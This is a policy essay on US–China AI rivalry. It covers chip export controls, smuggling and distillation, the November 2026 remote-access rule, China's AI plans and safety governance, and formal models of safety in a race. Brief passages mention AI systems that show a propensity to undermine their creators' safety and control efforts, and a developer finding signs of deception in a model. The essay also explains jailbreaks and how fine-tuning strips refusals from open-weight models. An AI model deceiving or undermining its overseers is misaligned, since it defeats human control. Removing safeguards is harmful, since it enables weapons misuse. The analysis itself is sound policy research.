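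Analysts have estimated how much of the American advantage such sales could give away. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that proposed changes to the rules could shrink the potential performance gap between chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* gives a wide range of estimates for total computing power, because the total depends on how many chips China would buy and whether developers learn to use very short (4-bit) numbers, which newer chips handle better.

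| Policy | US compute as a multiple of China's | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling in 2026 | 31 | Institute for Progress |
| Tighter restrictions than in May 2026 | About 11 | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's flagship B300 | Less than 4 | Institute for Progress |
| Unrestricted sales of the H200 | 1.2 to 6.7 | Institute for Progress |

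The first two rows both describe a strict policy, yet one number is nearly three times the other, so none of these figures is very reliable as a forecast. The direction is clearer, because Chinese developers have so little compute that even a moderate flow of good American chips would greatly improve their position. The last row assumes unrestricted sales, but the January rule allows less than that, and Washington refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A at all.

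It is unclear how many H200s have reached China. Observer reports that customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026. Some of that revenue may come from chips those customers use in other countries.

### Smuggling and distillation

Some controlled chips reach China illegally. Smugglers typically send servers to a buyer in a country without restrictions, who then ships them to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. According to Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents,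 such as procurement notices and building contracts, and found projects worth over $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power supply as well as chips.

The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, over possible smuggling. Malaysian officials are checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local arm were later moved elsewhere. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after newspapers reported on his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of passing information to Beijing. China denies the allegation, and the US attorney general said the same day that his department had not established that she was a spy. According to Observer, neither Huang nor Nvidia is accused of illegal sales.

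Distillation gets around the controls without moving any hardware. A developer only has to ask a stronger model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. American companies ban this, so developers send the questions through accounts opened under false identities. Anthropic quotes an article in Chinese state-owned media calling the practice a "back door" that China's AI companies depend on. A former ByteDance researcher said it spared those companies from building their own supply of training data.

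Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. The copier still needs a fair amount of compute and can copy only models it can query. Chinese companies could not use false accounts to query Mythos Preview, for example, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. A developer that relies on copying will also tend to stay behind whoever it copies. But a bigger American lead makes copying more worthwhile, because the model being copied is better. American companies also cannot protect a lead for long by keeping every good model to themselves, because they need customers to pay for their data centres. The White House has issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

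### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a foreign data centre. This was the largest gap in the controls, and using it was legal, or at least looked legal. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

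On 15 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later. Anyone who exports or passes on an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. That limit is roughly the power of 750 H100s, each rated at 15,840 TPP. About 60 of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips would reach it, if the 50 quadrillion operations a second in their specifications refers to 4-bit numbers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

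A Chinese developer might try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. BIS accounts for this by combining the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as if they were one site. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, so scattered sites would be hard to use without linking them. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

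Chip sellers must now ask foreign data centre operators who their customers are and who owns those customers. If an operator will not answer, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before making the sale. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, which online shops and social networks use.

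Lawyers doubt that all of this will survive a legal challenge. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would give it power over rented computing, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority it is now using. BIS also claims that its rules have prohibited much of this business since October 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

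US policy is still inconsistent. A Chinese company can apply to buy H200s and put them in Shanghai, within the January limits, but a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent that company more than about 750 H200s. The day after the BIS announcement, Trump called selling China less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. These sales let Washington see where the chips go and take a share of the money, and they may keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia. But they also give China back some of the compute that the November rule takes away.

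### Do the controls slow China down?

Leaders of top Chinese AI companies have called the shortage of compute a main constraint and blamed export controls for it. One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic treats such remarks as candid and suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. But the executives also have a motive to influence Washington, since they want to buy chips.

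The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence, because they would not smuggle servers or train their best models in Southeast Asia if they could get comparable chips at home. They were still doing so in October and November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that Nvidia had told data centres that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, and that investigators had found some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in a data centre that China Telecom was using.

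It is hard to say how many months of lead the controls have produced. After four years, Chinese models were still only months behind. Supporters reply that the gap would be smaller, or would have closed, if China had been able to buy chips freely, and that loopholes explain why it is not larger. Both claims may be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. If loopholes matter as much as supporters believe, the remote-access rule should visibly widen the gap for Chinese models trained in 2027. If the rule is well enforced and the gap barely changes, talent and better methods matter more than supporters think.

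Critics say the controls are also strengthening the competitor they are meant to hold back. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, few wanted Huawei's. By Huang's account, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero in 2025, which left Huawei and smaller firms with customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Those sales pay for research, and the customers' engineers learn to write software for Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, about three-quarters of the H200's, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, though its memory is a third slower. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, hopes to have 30% of the world market for ordinary memory chips by 2030.

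Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls, so it would be trying to replace American chips anyway. Anthropic also sees little sign that the effort is working. China still cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and Huawei's planned output of computing power is a small and shrinking fraction of Nvidia's.

Export controls on finished chips increase China's demand for domestic ones, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how many its factories can produce. As long as the machine controls hold, Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet that demand, so an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's compute and takes few sales from Huawei. Over five to ten years the balance could reverse, because a protected home market helps an industry most when it has time to learn. Controls that work well until 2028 could leave China with a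 stronger chip industry in 2035 than it would have had without them. How someone judges the controls should therefore depend partly on when they expect the transition to come, since this long-run effect hardly matters to someone who expects it within three years.

### Would China get powerful AI anyway?

Even in Anthropic's good scenario, China matches the 2028 American model by 2029 or 2030. An American lead delays China from reaching that level but doesn't prevent it. Anyone who thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence would be intolerable has to explain what happens after the delay.

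Supporters give two answers. The first is that the US can use the months before China catches up, as Firefox's developers did when they repaired their browser before attackers had a similar tool. The second is that the lead will grow. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute will compound into a durable advantage in AI, because developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI systems.

The first answer is sound but modest, because it requires defenders to know what to prepare for and to act in time. The second depends on how strong the feedback loop turns out to be. A strong loop would also make the lead more dangerous to hold, because the leading developer would have less and less time to check each new system. Even an 18-month lead over China would do little to reduce that danger if the developer's own systems changed radically every few weeks.

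### Do controls make relations worse?

Melanie Sisson argues that the October 2022 export controls damaged relations and that Beijing has reason to see them as directed against China. Washington openly says it wants to preserve American technological superiority, and because AI matters to the whole economy, Beijing sees a limit on compute as a limit on China's growth. China has responded with its own export controls on rare earths, metals that many advanced products need.

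However, the two governments kept talking. President Xi attended a state dinner in Washington in September 2026 while controls were still in place, and Huang was among the guests. The dinner is evidence that controls don't make diplomacy impossible. It is weaker evidence that they do no harm, because Washington had relaxed its H200 policy nine months earlier and did not issue the remote-access rule until two months after the dinner. Beijing's response to that rule will be more informative.

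The harm from the controls probably depends on their purpose and whether Beijing believes what Washington says about it. A government that restricts chips to keep them out of weapons can say what would satisfy it, but one that wants to stay permanently ahead has nothing to offer, because any progress by the other side is a reason to tighten further. Supporters of a lead rarely say at what point they would relax the controls. They need to if they want to use the controls as leverage, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions over a restriction that can never be lifted.

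### Who restrains the winner?

The argument about repression applies to democracies too. Presidents, generals and chief executives depend on people who can refuse. Soldiers can disobey an illegal order, officials can leak it, and engineers can resign. If AI did most of the work of an army, a police force and a civil service, whoever controlled the AI would need the consent of far fewer people. Elections and courts would still exist, but they also depend on people being willing to enforce their decisions.

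Anthropic answers that responsibility for the technology belongs with democratically elected governments. This is persuasive as a comparison with the Communist Party, because American leaders start with more checks on them and can lose office. But it shows only that an American winner would be better than a Chinese one, not that the United States should be two years ahead instead of six months. Other countries have AI good enough to resist coercion if the American lead is small, but if it is large they have to trust American institutions to keep restraining the country's leaders while AI is changing how those institutions work.

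A larger lead could also help keep power dispersed. Governments centralise power in emergencies, and a country that feels safe has less reason to hand its AI programme to a small secret group. But the effect depends largely on how the country gets its lead. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President restores the American advantage by concentrating compute in one company. This widens the lead over China but removes the domestic rivals who could have exposed or resisted an abuse of power. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to take charge of building superintelligence, and trusted the constitution and the military chain of command to keep it in check.

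The rules so far favour the United States over other democracies, although supporters often speak of a lead for "democracies". Under the November rule, companies from Brazil and Indonesia, which both hold competitive elections, need licences for advanced chips, while American companies operating there do not. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the same rule, and those without a separate approval face immediate disruption. BIS has practical reasons for these restrictions, mainly the risk of smuggling, but they put more of the world's compute under the control of a few American firms and the officials who license their exports. A lead shared among several countries, with outside auditors and more than one developer at the frontier, would carry less risk of concentrated control, but it would be harder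 to protect from theft.

### Can anyone spend the lead?

The argument that a larger lead would allow more time for safety work assumes that someone will use the time that way. The United States may be seven months ahead of China, but an American company that pauses to examine a worrying model could still fall behind its American competitors.

If an American company paused for four months, or about 17 weeks, almost half of a seven-month American lead over China would remain. But a model has typically held first place on Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so the top position would probably change hands two or three times during the pause. By the time the company resumed, several newer models, probably American, would have passed its own, and some of its customers would have left. The pause would have hurt the company badly without slowing American progress much, and the competitors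 that overtook it might have been less careful.

The seven weeks are a rough guide, because a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top, and a model that drops to second place may be only slightly worse than the new leader. Still, American companies are clearly much closer to one another than to China, and a longer national lead would not widen the gaps between them. If the United States got the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, each American company would have two years' protection from Chinese competition but still only weeks from its American rivals.

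American companies could use their lead over China only if they all slowed down together. They might agree to do so among themselves, though competition law makes such agreements risky and any company could cheat. More likely, the government would have to require the same tests or the same pause from all of them. A large lead would make that requirement easier to defend in Congress, because companies could argue less convincingly that any delay would let China win. The current lead of six months would already be enough for a joint pause of three or four, but the United States has no means of arranging one at present.

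## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

The usual objection to an American pause, even a joint one, is that China would use the time to get ahead, which assumes that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. In a race, each side speeds up mainly because it fears the other will get there first. A country can compete hard in AI without racing to superintelligence. It may want to sell models abroad, automate its factories and arm its drones, and give little thought to machines far more capable than people. China's leaders, companies and armed forces also want different things from AI, so an answer that fits one may be wrong for the others.

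### What has the leadership asked for?

China's main AI policy, known as AI Plus, is about adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and expects China to be a "smart society" by 2035. None of these targets concerns how capable the best Chinese model should be. A related policy for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims to get three to five general-purpose models into deep use in that sector.

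The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 goes a little further. In Euclera's English translation, a chapter on computing and algorithms encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The same chapter promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A list of brain science projects includes a firmer commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". None of these clauses gives a date or a budget. AI Plus has its own chapter, which covers applications from crop breeding to elderly care.

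Specialists disagree about how much to read into the words "general AI" in China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Stanford's DigiChina, Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which emphasizes the range of a system's uses rather than how humanlike its intelligence is. This is weak evidence, since Chinese speakers use the same term for AGI. Her better argument is that AGI is missing from the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, so officials seem to regard it as a subject for longer-term research.

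Beijing still treats AI as urgent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the same collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. He also notes its military language about storming fortified positions and winning the initiative in "fierce international competition", and finds the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, because both governments want to speed up development and adoption. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years ago Chinese science officials still saw themselves as catching up. But some of the plan's most forceful promises concern self-reliance, including "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and other products in which China is weak.

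China's messages to other governments have the same focus. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points on topics such as digital infrastructure, shared data and help for poorer countries, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Xi didn't mention them either in his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), which covered open source, AI in traditional industries and 5,000 training places for developing countries. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he called for "the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). Beijing avoids the word "superintelligence" even when Washington uses it. The US government calls its new talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Chinese spokesman in Yeni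 Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

Speeches to foreign audiences are weak evidence, since a government that was racing would have good reason to sound peaceful. AI Plus and the five-year plan are stronger evidence because officials and banks act on them, and provincial governments can only pursue goals they have been told about. A small secret programme could still exist, but it would have to compete with other users in China for scarce chips.

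### What do the companies want?

Some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI or superintelligence, which the plan barely mentions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, as Costigan notes. At Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only the beginning and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. That total includes ordinary cloud computing, so it overstates Alibaba's spending on superintelligence.

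Beijing influences these companies mainly through government purchasing and subsidies. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gives several examples in the DigiChina collection. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Z.ai adapted its models to chips from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, before the plan was final, because large public contracts had in effect come to require it. Sun says the state does not tell companies which models to build. Ben Murphy, a translator at CSET, adds that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes on state-funded projects. Founders may therefore try to build superintelligence, but those who need revenue soon will do better selling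 software to factories and ministries.

This arrangement could bring China close to superintelligence without anyone in Beijing having decided to pursue it. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and if Chinese companies keep matching the American frontier, they will approach superintelligence whenever American companies do. They would be racing for customers and reputation, much as American companies race one another. But overtaking American companies would be harder than following them, because Chinese companies would have to find new methods themselves, with far less compute.

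### What do the armed forces want?

China's five-year plan gives priority to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, uncrewed and autonomous systems and networked information, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Anthropic reports that PLA strategists see this shift as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. Anthropic also expects that a government could field a new targeting or drone-swarm capability within weeks of an AI model acquiring it.

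These are serious ambitions, but an army can pursue most of them, including drone swarms, without superintelligence, using models that already exist or soon will. The PLA may matter more because it could make China's leaders afraid of American AI, since military planners have to consider the worst that the other side might do. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". If China's leaders come to see American models that way, they could start racing out of fear, even if superintelligence had never appealed to them.

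### How does China handle the risks?

Beijing regulates its AI companies, which a government that put winning a race above all else probably would not do. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to complete security assessments and algorithm filings, according to *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the binding rules exist mainly because the Communist Party wants to control politically sensitive content. A model that passes a political test can still help someone make a weapon.

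The plan also endorses what it calls "trigger-based" regulation. According to Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, regulators using this approach let a technology spread and step in quickly once a concrete harm appears. This suits problems that begin small, such as fraud with fake videos. It would work poorly for loss of control if the first clear case were irreversible.

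Chinese officials and their advisers have begun to write about such dangers. In September 2025 two bodies under the internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers nearly 30 risks, including that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Experts from Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it. It calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control (China Daily, 2025).

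The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think China still gives development more weight than risk. But they expect Beijing to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than Washington would. Four months after the framework's first version, the same standards body had drafted an outline of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

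In a July 2026 speech, Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she is not sure he means the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad. Chinese officials have also used "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal seemed to extend the idea to human judgement in general.

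Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, links the change of tone to China's technical progress. She writes that Chinese decision-makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, a smaller gap makes Beijing more careful, whereas Anthropic expects a smaller gap to make governments delay regulation. Lu leaves open whether words will lead to action. China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves, although Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

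Chinese researchers, including the Shanghai laboratory and a group at Peking University, also publish work on the safety of frontier systems and the risks of AGI. At an international meeting in Shanghai in 2025, leading Chinese scientists agreed with foreign colleagues that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts".

Company practice is weaker. Only three of 13 developers had published safety results, and Anthropic notes that none of the 13 had disclosed tests of whether its models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some may have run such tests privately, so the figure is better evidence of how much developers disclose than of how careful they are.

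CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of harmful requests, against 8% for American models, has a similar limit, because it came from one common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's training to refuse). The result shows that DeepSeek had done little to protect its model against a well-known trick, but it doesn't show that the American models were safe, since a model that resists one jailbreak may give way to another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a similar weakness and failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models did.

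### What do open weights do to safeguards?

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it further, which changes its parameters. Anyone who has those parameters can undo the change by training the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less compute than building the model did. A company that keeps its model closed can also filter questions and answers, ban suspicious accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. These protections don't cover a copy on someone else's computer, and the developer can't recall that copy.

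Even a DeepSeek model that refused every malicious request would therefore offer little protection against a determined user who had downloaded it. "One-click control" would be equally useless, because nobody in Beijing could control the downloaded copy. The 2025 framework acknowledges that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposes specifically for open models is that developers and officials assess flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Its proposal that developers leave sensitive material about weapons out of the training data would work better. Someone who removed the refusals would then have a model with less knowledge of weapons, and would have to supply what was missing.

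China also lets its companies give their models away. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let them hand their best work to its rival. Sun sees DeepSeek's open releases as a commercial bet that a company short of compute can give away its model and compete on efficiency. Schaefer sees a national advantage too, since foreign customers who build on Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese technology.

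This evidence may not last, since Anthropic says Chinese developers have started to keep their best models to themselves, and Arcesati mentions media reports that restrictions on access to Chinese open models may be coming. Neither would prove that China had begun to race, because the motive could be commercial. Schaefer points out that training at the frontier is expensive, and a company can charge more for a model that its customers cannot download.

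### How do Chinese analysts see the rivalry?

Many Chinese commentators describe AI in terms of prosperity. Long Yongtu, who negotiated China's entry into the World Trade Organization, said at the time of the Shanghai conference that people should judge success by whether AI improves lives rather than by model rankings, according to ECNS's *Push to make AI a resource for all hailed* (2026). ECNS is a state outlet, so the remark is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese officials say in private.

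Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the idea of an AI race is misleading because the supply chains, researchers and open-source software behind AI still cross borders. She also considers it harmful because people who think they are in a race put speed first, share less about risks, and read the other side's precautions as hostile moves.

Xiao worries most that a malfunction could look like an attack. If one country's AI system failed and disrupted a power grid, for example, officials in the other might have to decide very quickly whether it was deliberate. With little trust between the two governments, those officials might assume it was. She proposes modest first steps, such as exchanges on how to test models, exercises based on system failures and agreement on what basic terms mean.

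Xiao wants the two governments to manage AI risks separately from their competition over capabilities, which she accepts will continue. Her essay is therefore better evidence that influential Chinese scholars want talks than that the leadership has no interest in superintelligence. It also does not explain how to keep risk management separate from competition when some of the information most useful for managing risks, such as what a new model can do when it attacks a computer network, is also information about capabilities.

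### Which reading fits better?

China's actions, as well as official speeches, suggest that it is not racing to build superintelligence. The state focuses its influence on procurement, domestic chips and industrial uses. Companies deployed roughly 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, more than 80% of them in China, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by ECNS. The state has not merged its AI companies or picked one to build AGI, and its highest leaders have not publicly set a date for general AI. These would be odd choices for a government that expected the rivalry to end in a sprint to superintelligence.

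China's emphasis on adoption and efficiency may instead reflect its shortage of chips. A country without enough chips for enormous training runs would talk about these goals whether or not it wanted superintelligence. Schaefer thinks American export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has, partly by moving organisations onto shared cloud services. About 28% of organisations in China use these services, compared with about 60% in the United States. If China had ten times as many chips, its leaders might take more interest in superintelligence. The clauses on general AI and giant clusters suggest that they want to keep that option open, and companies such as Alibaba would be ready to pursue it.

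Evidence up to late November 2026 suggests that China's leadership is competing hard to get economic and military strength from AI, and that superintelligence is at most a research interest for it. This evidence is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do in 2028, because the same leaders could change course quickly if they got more chips or became alarmed enough. The description also does not fit China's AI companies, some of which are already trying to build AGI.

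The most informative sign of a change in policy would be how Beijing uses its planned computing clusters. If it reserves them for one or two developers to train ever larger models, it will be hard to describe the policy as adoption. If it rents them out to hospitals, manufacturers and small software firms, that description will still fit. Clusters on this scale would need a lot of electricity and chips, so foreign governments should be able to detect them, and they cost too much to build for show.

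It would also be evidence of a race if the Chinese government moved general AI from a clause in a five-year plan to the annual work report and set a deadline for it. A turn away from open models would be harder to interpret, because a company might want revenue, a regulator might fear misuse, and a security agency might want secrecy. The accompanying rules would help distinguish these motives. A government worried about safety would make developers pass strict tests and sometimes delay a leading model that failed, while a government that was racing would exempt its best developers and hurry them along.

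The most direct test of whether China is racing would be an American slowdown. Chinese companies that mainly follow would probably slow down too, since they would have less to copy, while a government determined to build superintelligence first would put more resources into overtaking the United States. Washington would have to give up some of its lead to find out, but Beijing's response to even a short joint pause would be better evidence than anything in the five-year plan.

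## Does competition between the two countries make AI less safe?

American developers may hurry because of China even if Beijing is not trying to build superintelligence first. Safety work takes time and uses chips that could train stronger models or serve customers. A company that sees signs of deception in a new model, for example, can release it anyway or spend months finding out what went wrong, and it can more easily spare those months if no rival is close behind. A developer that fears being overtaken therefore has a reason to do less safety work than it would if it had no rivals.

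*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and could push officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. This is plausible, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is and what would relieve it. Several economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to study both questions.

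### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

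Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so the gamble is worth about that much to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard will therefore cut its safety if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

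The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to d/e, or full safety if d/e is 1 or more, without provoking the laggard into overtaking it. Choosing less safety would add risk for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
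| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A lead of 0.1 equals a tenth of the delay that full precautions would cause, so if full precautions took 20 months, the lead would be two months. At full enmity, the leader can spend at most those two months on safety. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend four months, because the laggard would rather lose to a careful rival than win with a more dangerous system.

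In the formula, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so it supports both a larger American lead and better relations with China. But the two aims can conflict. If export controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, then under the formula the leader could take no more safety precautions than before.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity toward its rivals, but it is the trailing team's enmity that limits how cautious the leader can be. If the United States leads, how cautious its developers can be depends on how much China minds an American victory. American fear of a Chinese victory doesn't enter the formula directly. In practice, however, American developers have to guess how desperate their Chinese rivals are, and if they overestimate this, they will give up safety unnecessarily.

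More teams make the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is then usually closer to the leader. Suppose the largest possible gap in ability between teams equals the progress a team gives up by taking full precautions, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. In a model with these assumptions, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. It falls to 50% if two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the effect of adding teams is relevant to a country with several leading AI companies.

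### Luck, secrecy and desperate laggards

In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small improvement in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In a perfectly decisive race, the result is the same d/e as in the 2013 model. When luck decides almost everything, both states take full precautions, because cutting corners barely improves their chances of winning.

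The main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the US government spent heavily and went ahead with the first nuclear test, although some of its physicists still worried about a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. In AI, a lead may be closer to decisive because more compute has improved models fairly predictably, though a surprise in training methods could still overturn it.

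Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. In one version, with full enmity and both states equally able to cause the disaster, safety is half what it would be if only the winner could cause one. This kind of race seems closer to the position of the United States and China, which are both building powerful systems a few months apart.

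A larger lead does not always make AI safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states choosing when to deploy a technology that they don't yet know how to make safe. If the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard is close enough to have a chance of winning, it will risk deploying an unsafe version, and catching up would lower the danger to both. A laggard that is far behind, or less hostile, holds back. A somewhat longer American lead could therefore be the most dangerous if it left China desperate but still close enough to win. In the same model, safety research that makes a risky technology safer can also encourage states to deploy it sooner, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

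The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about everyone's abilities usually increases the danger, because close rivals discover how close they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in very decisive races. In other races openness helps, because states that are far apart can compete less intensely. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, when it had 40 itself.

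*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason to prefer openness. A company that can hide its progress can build up a large lead before its rival responds. In their model, two companies can speed up or stop at any time while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up, out of self-interest and without any agreement. At levels in between, either racing or waiting can last. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

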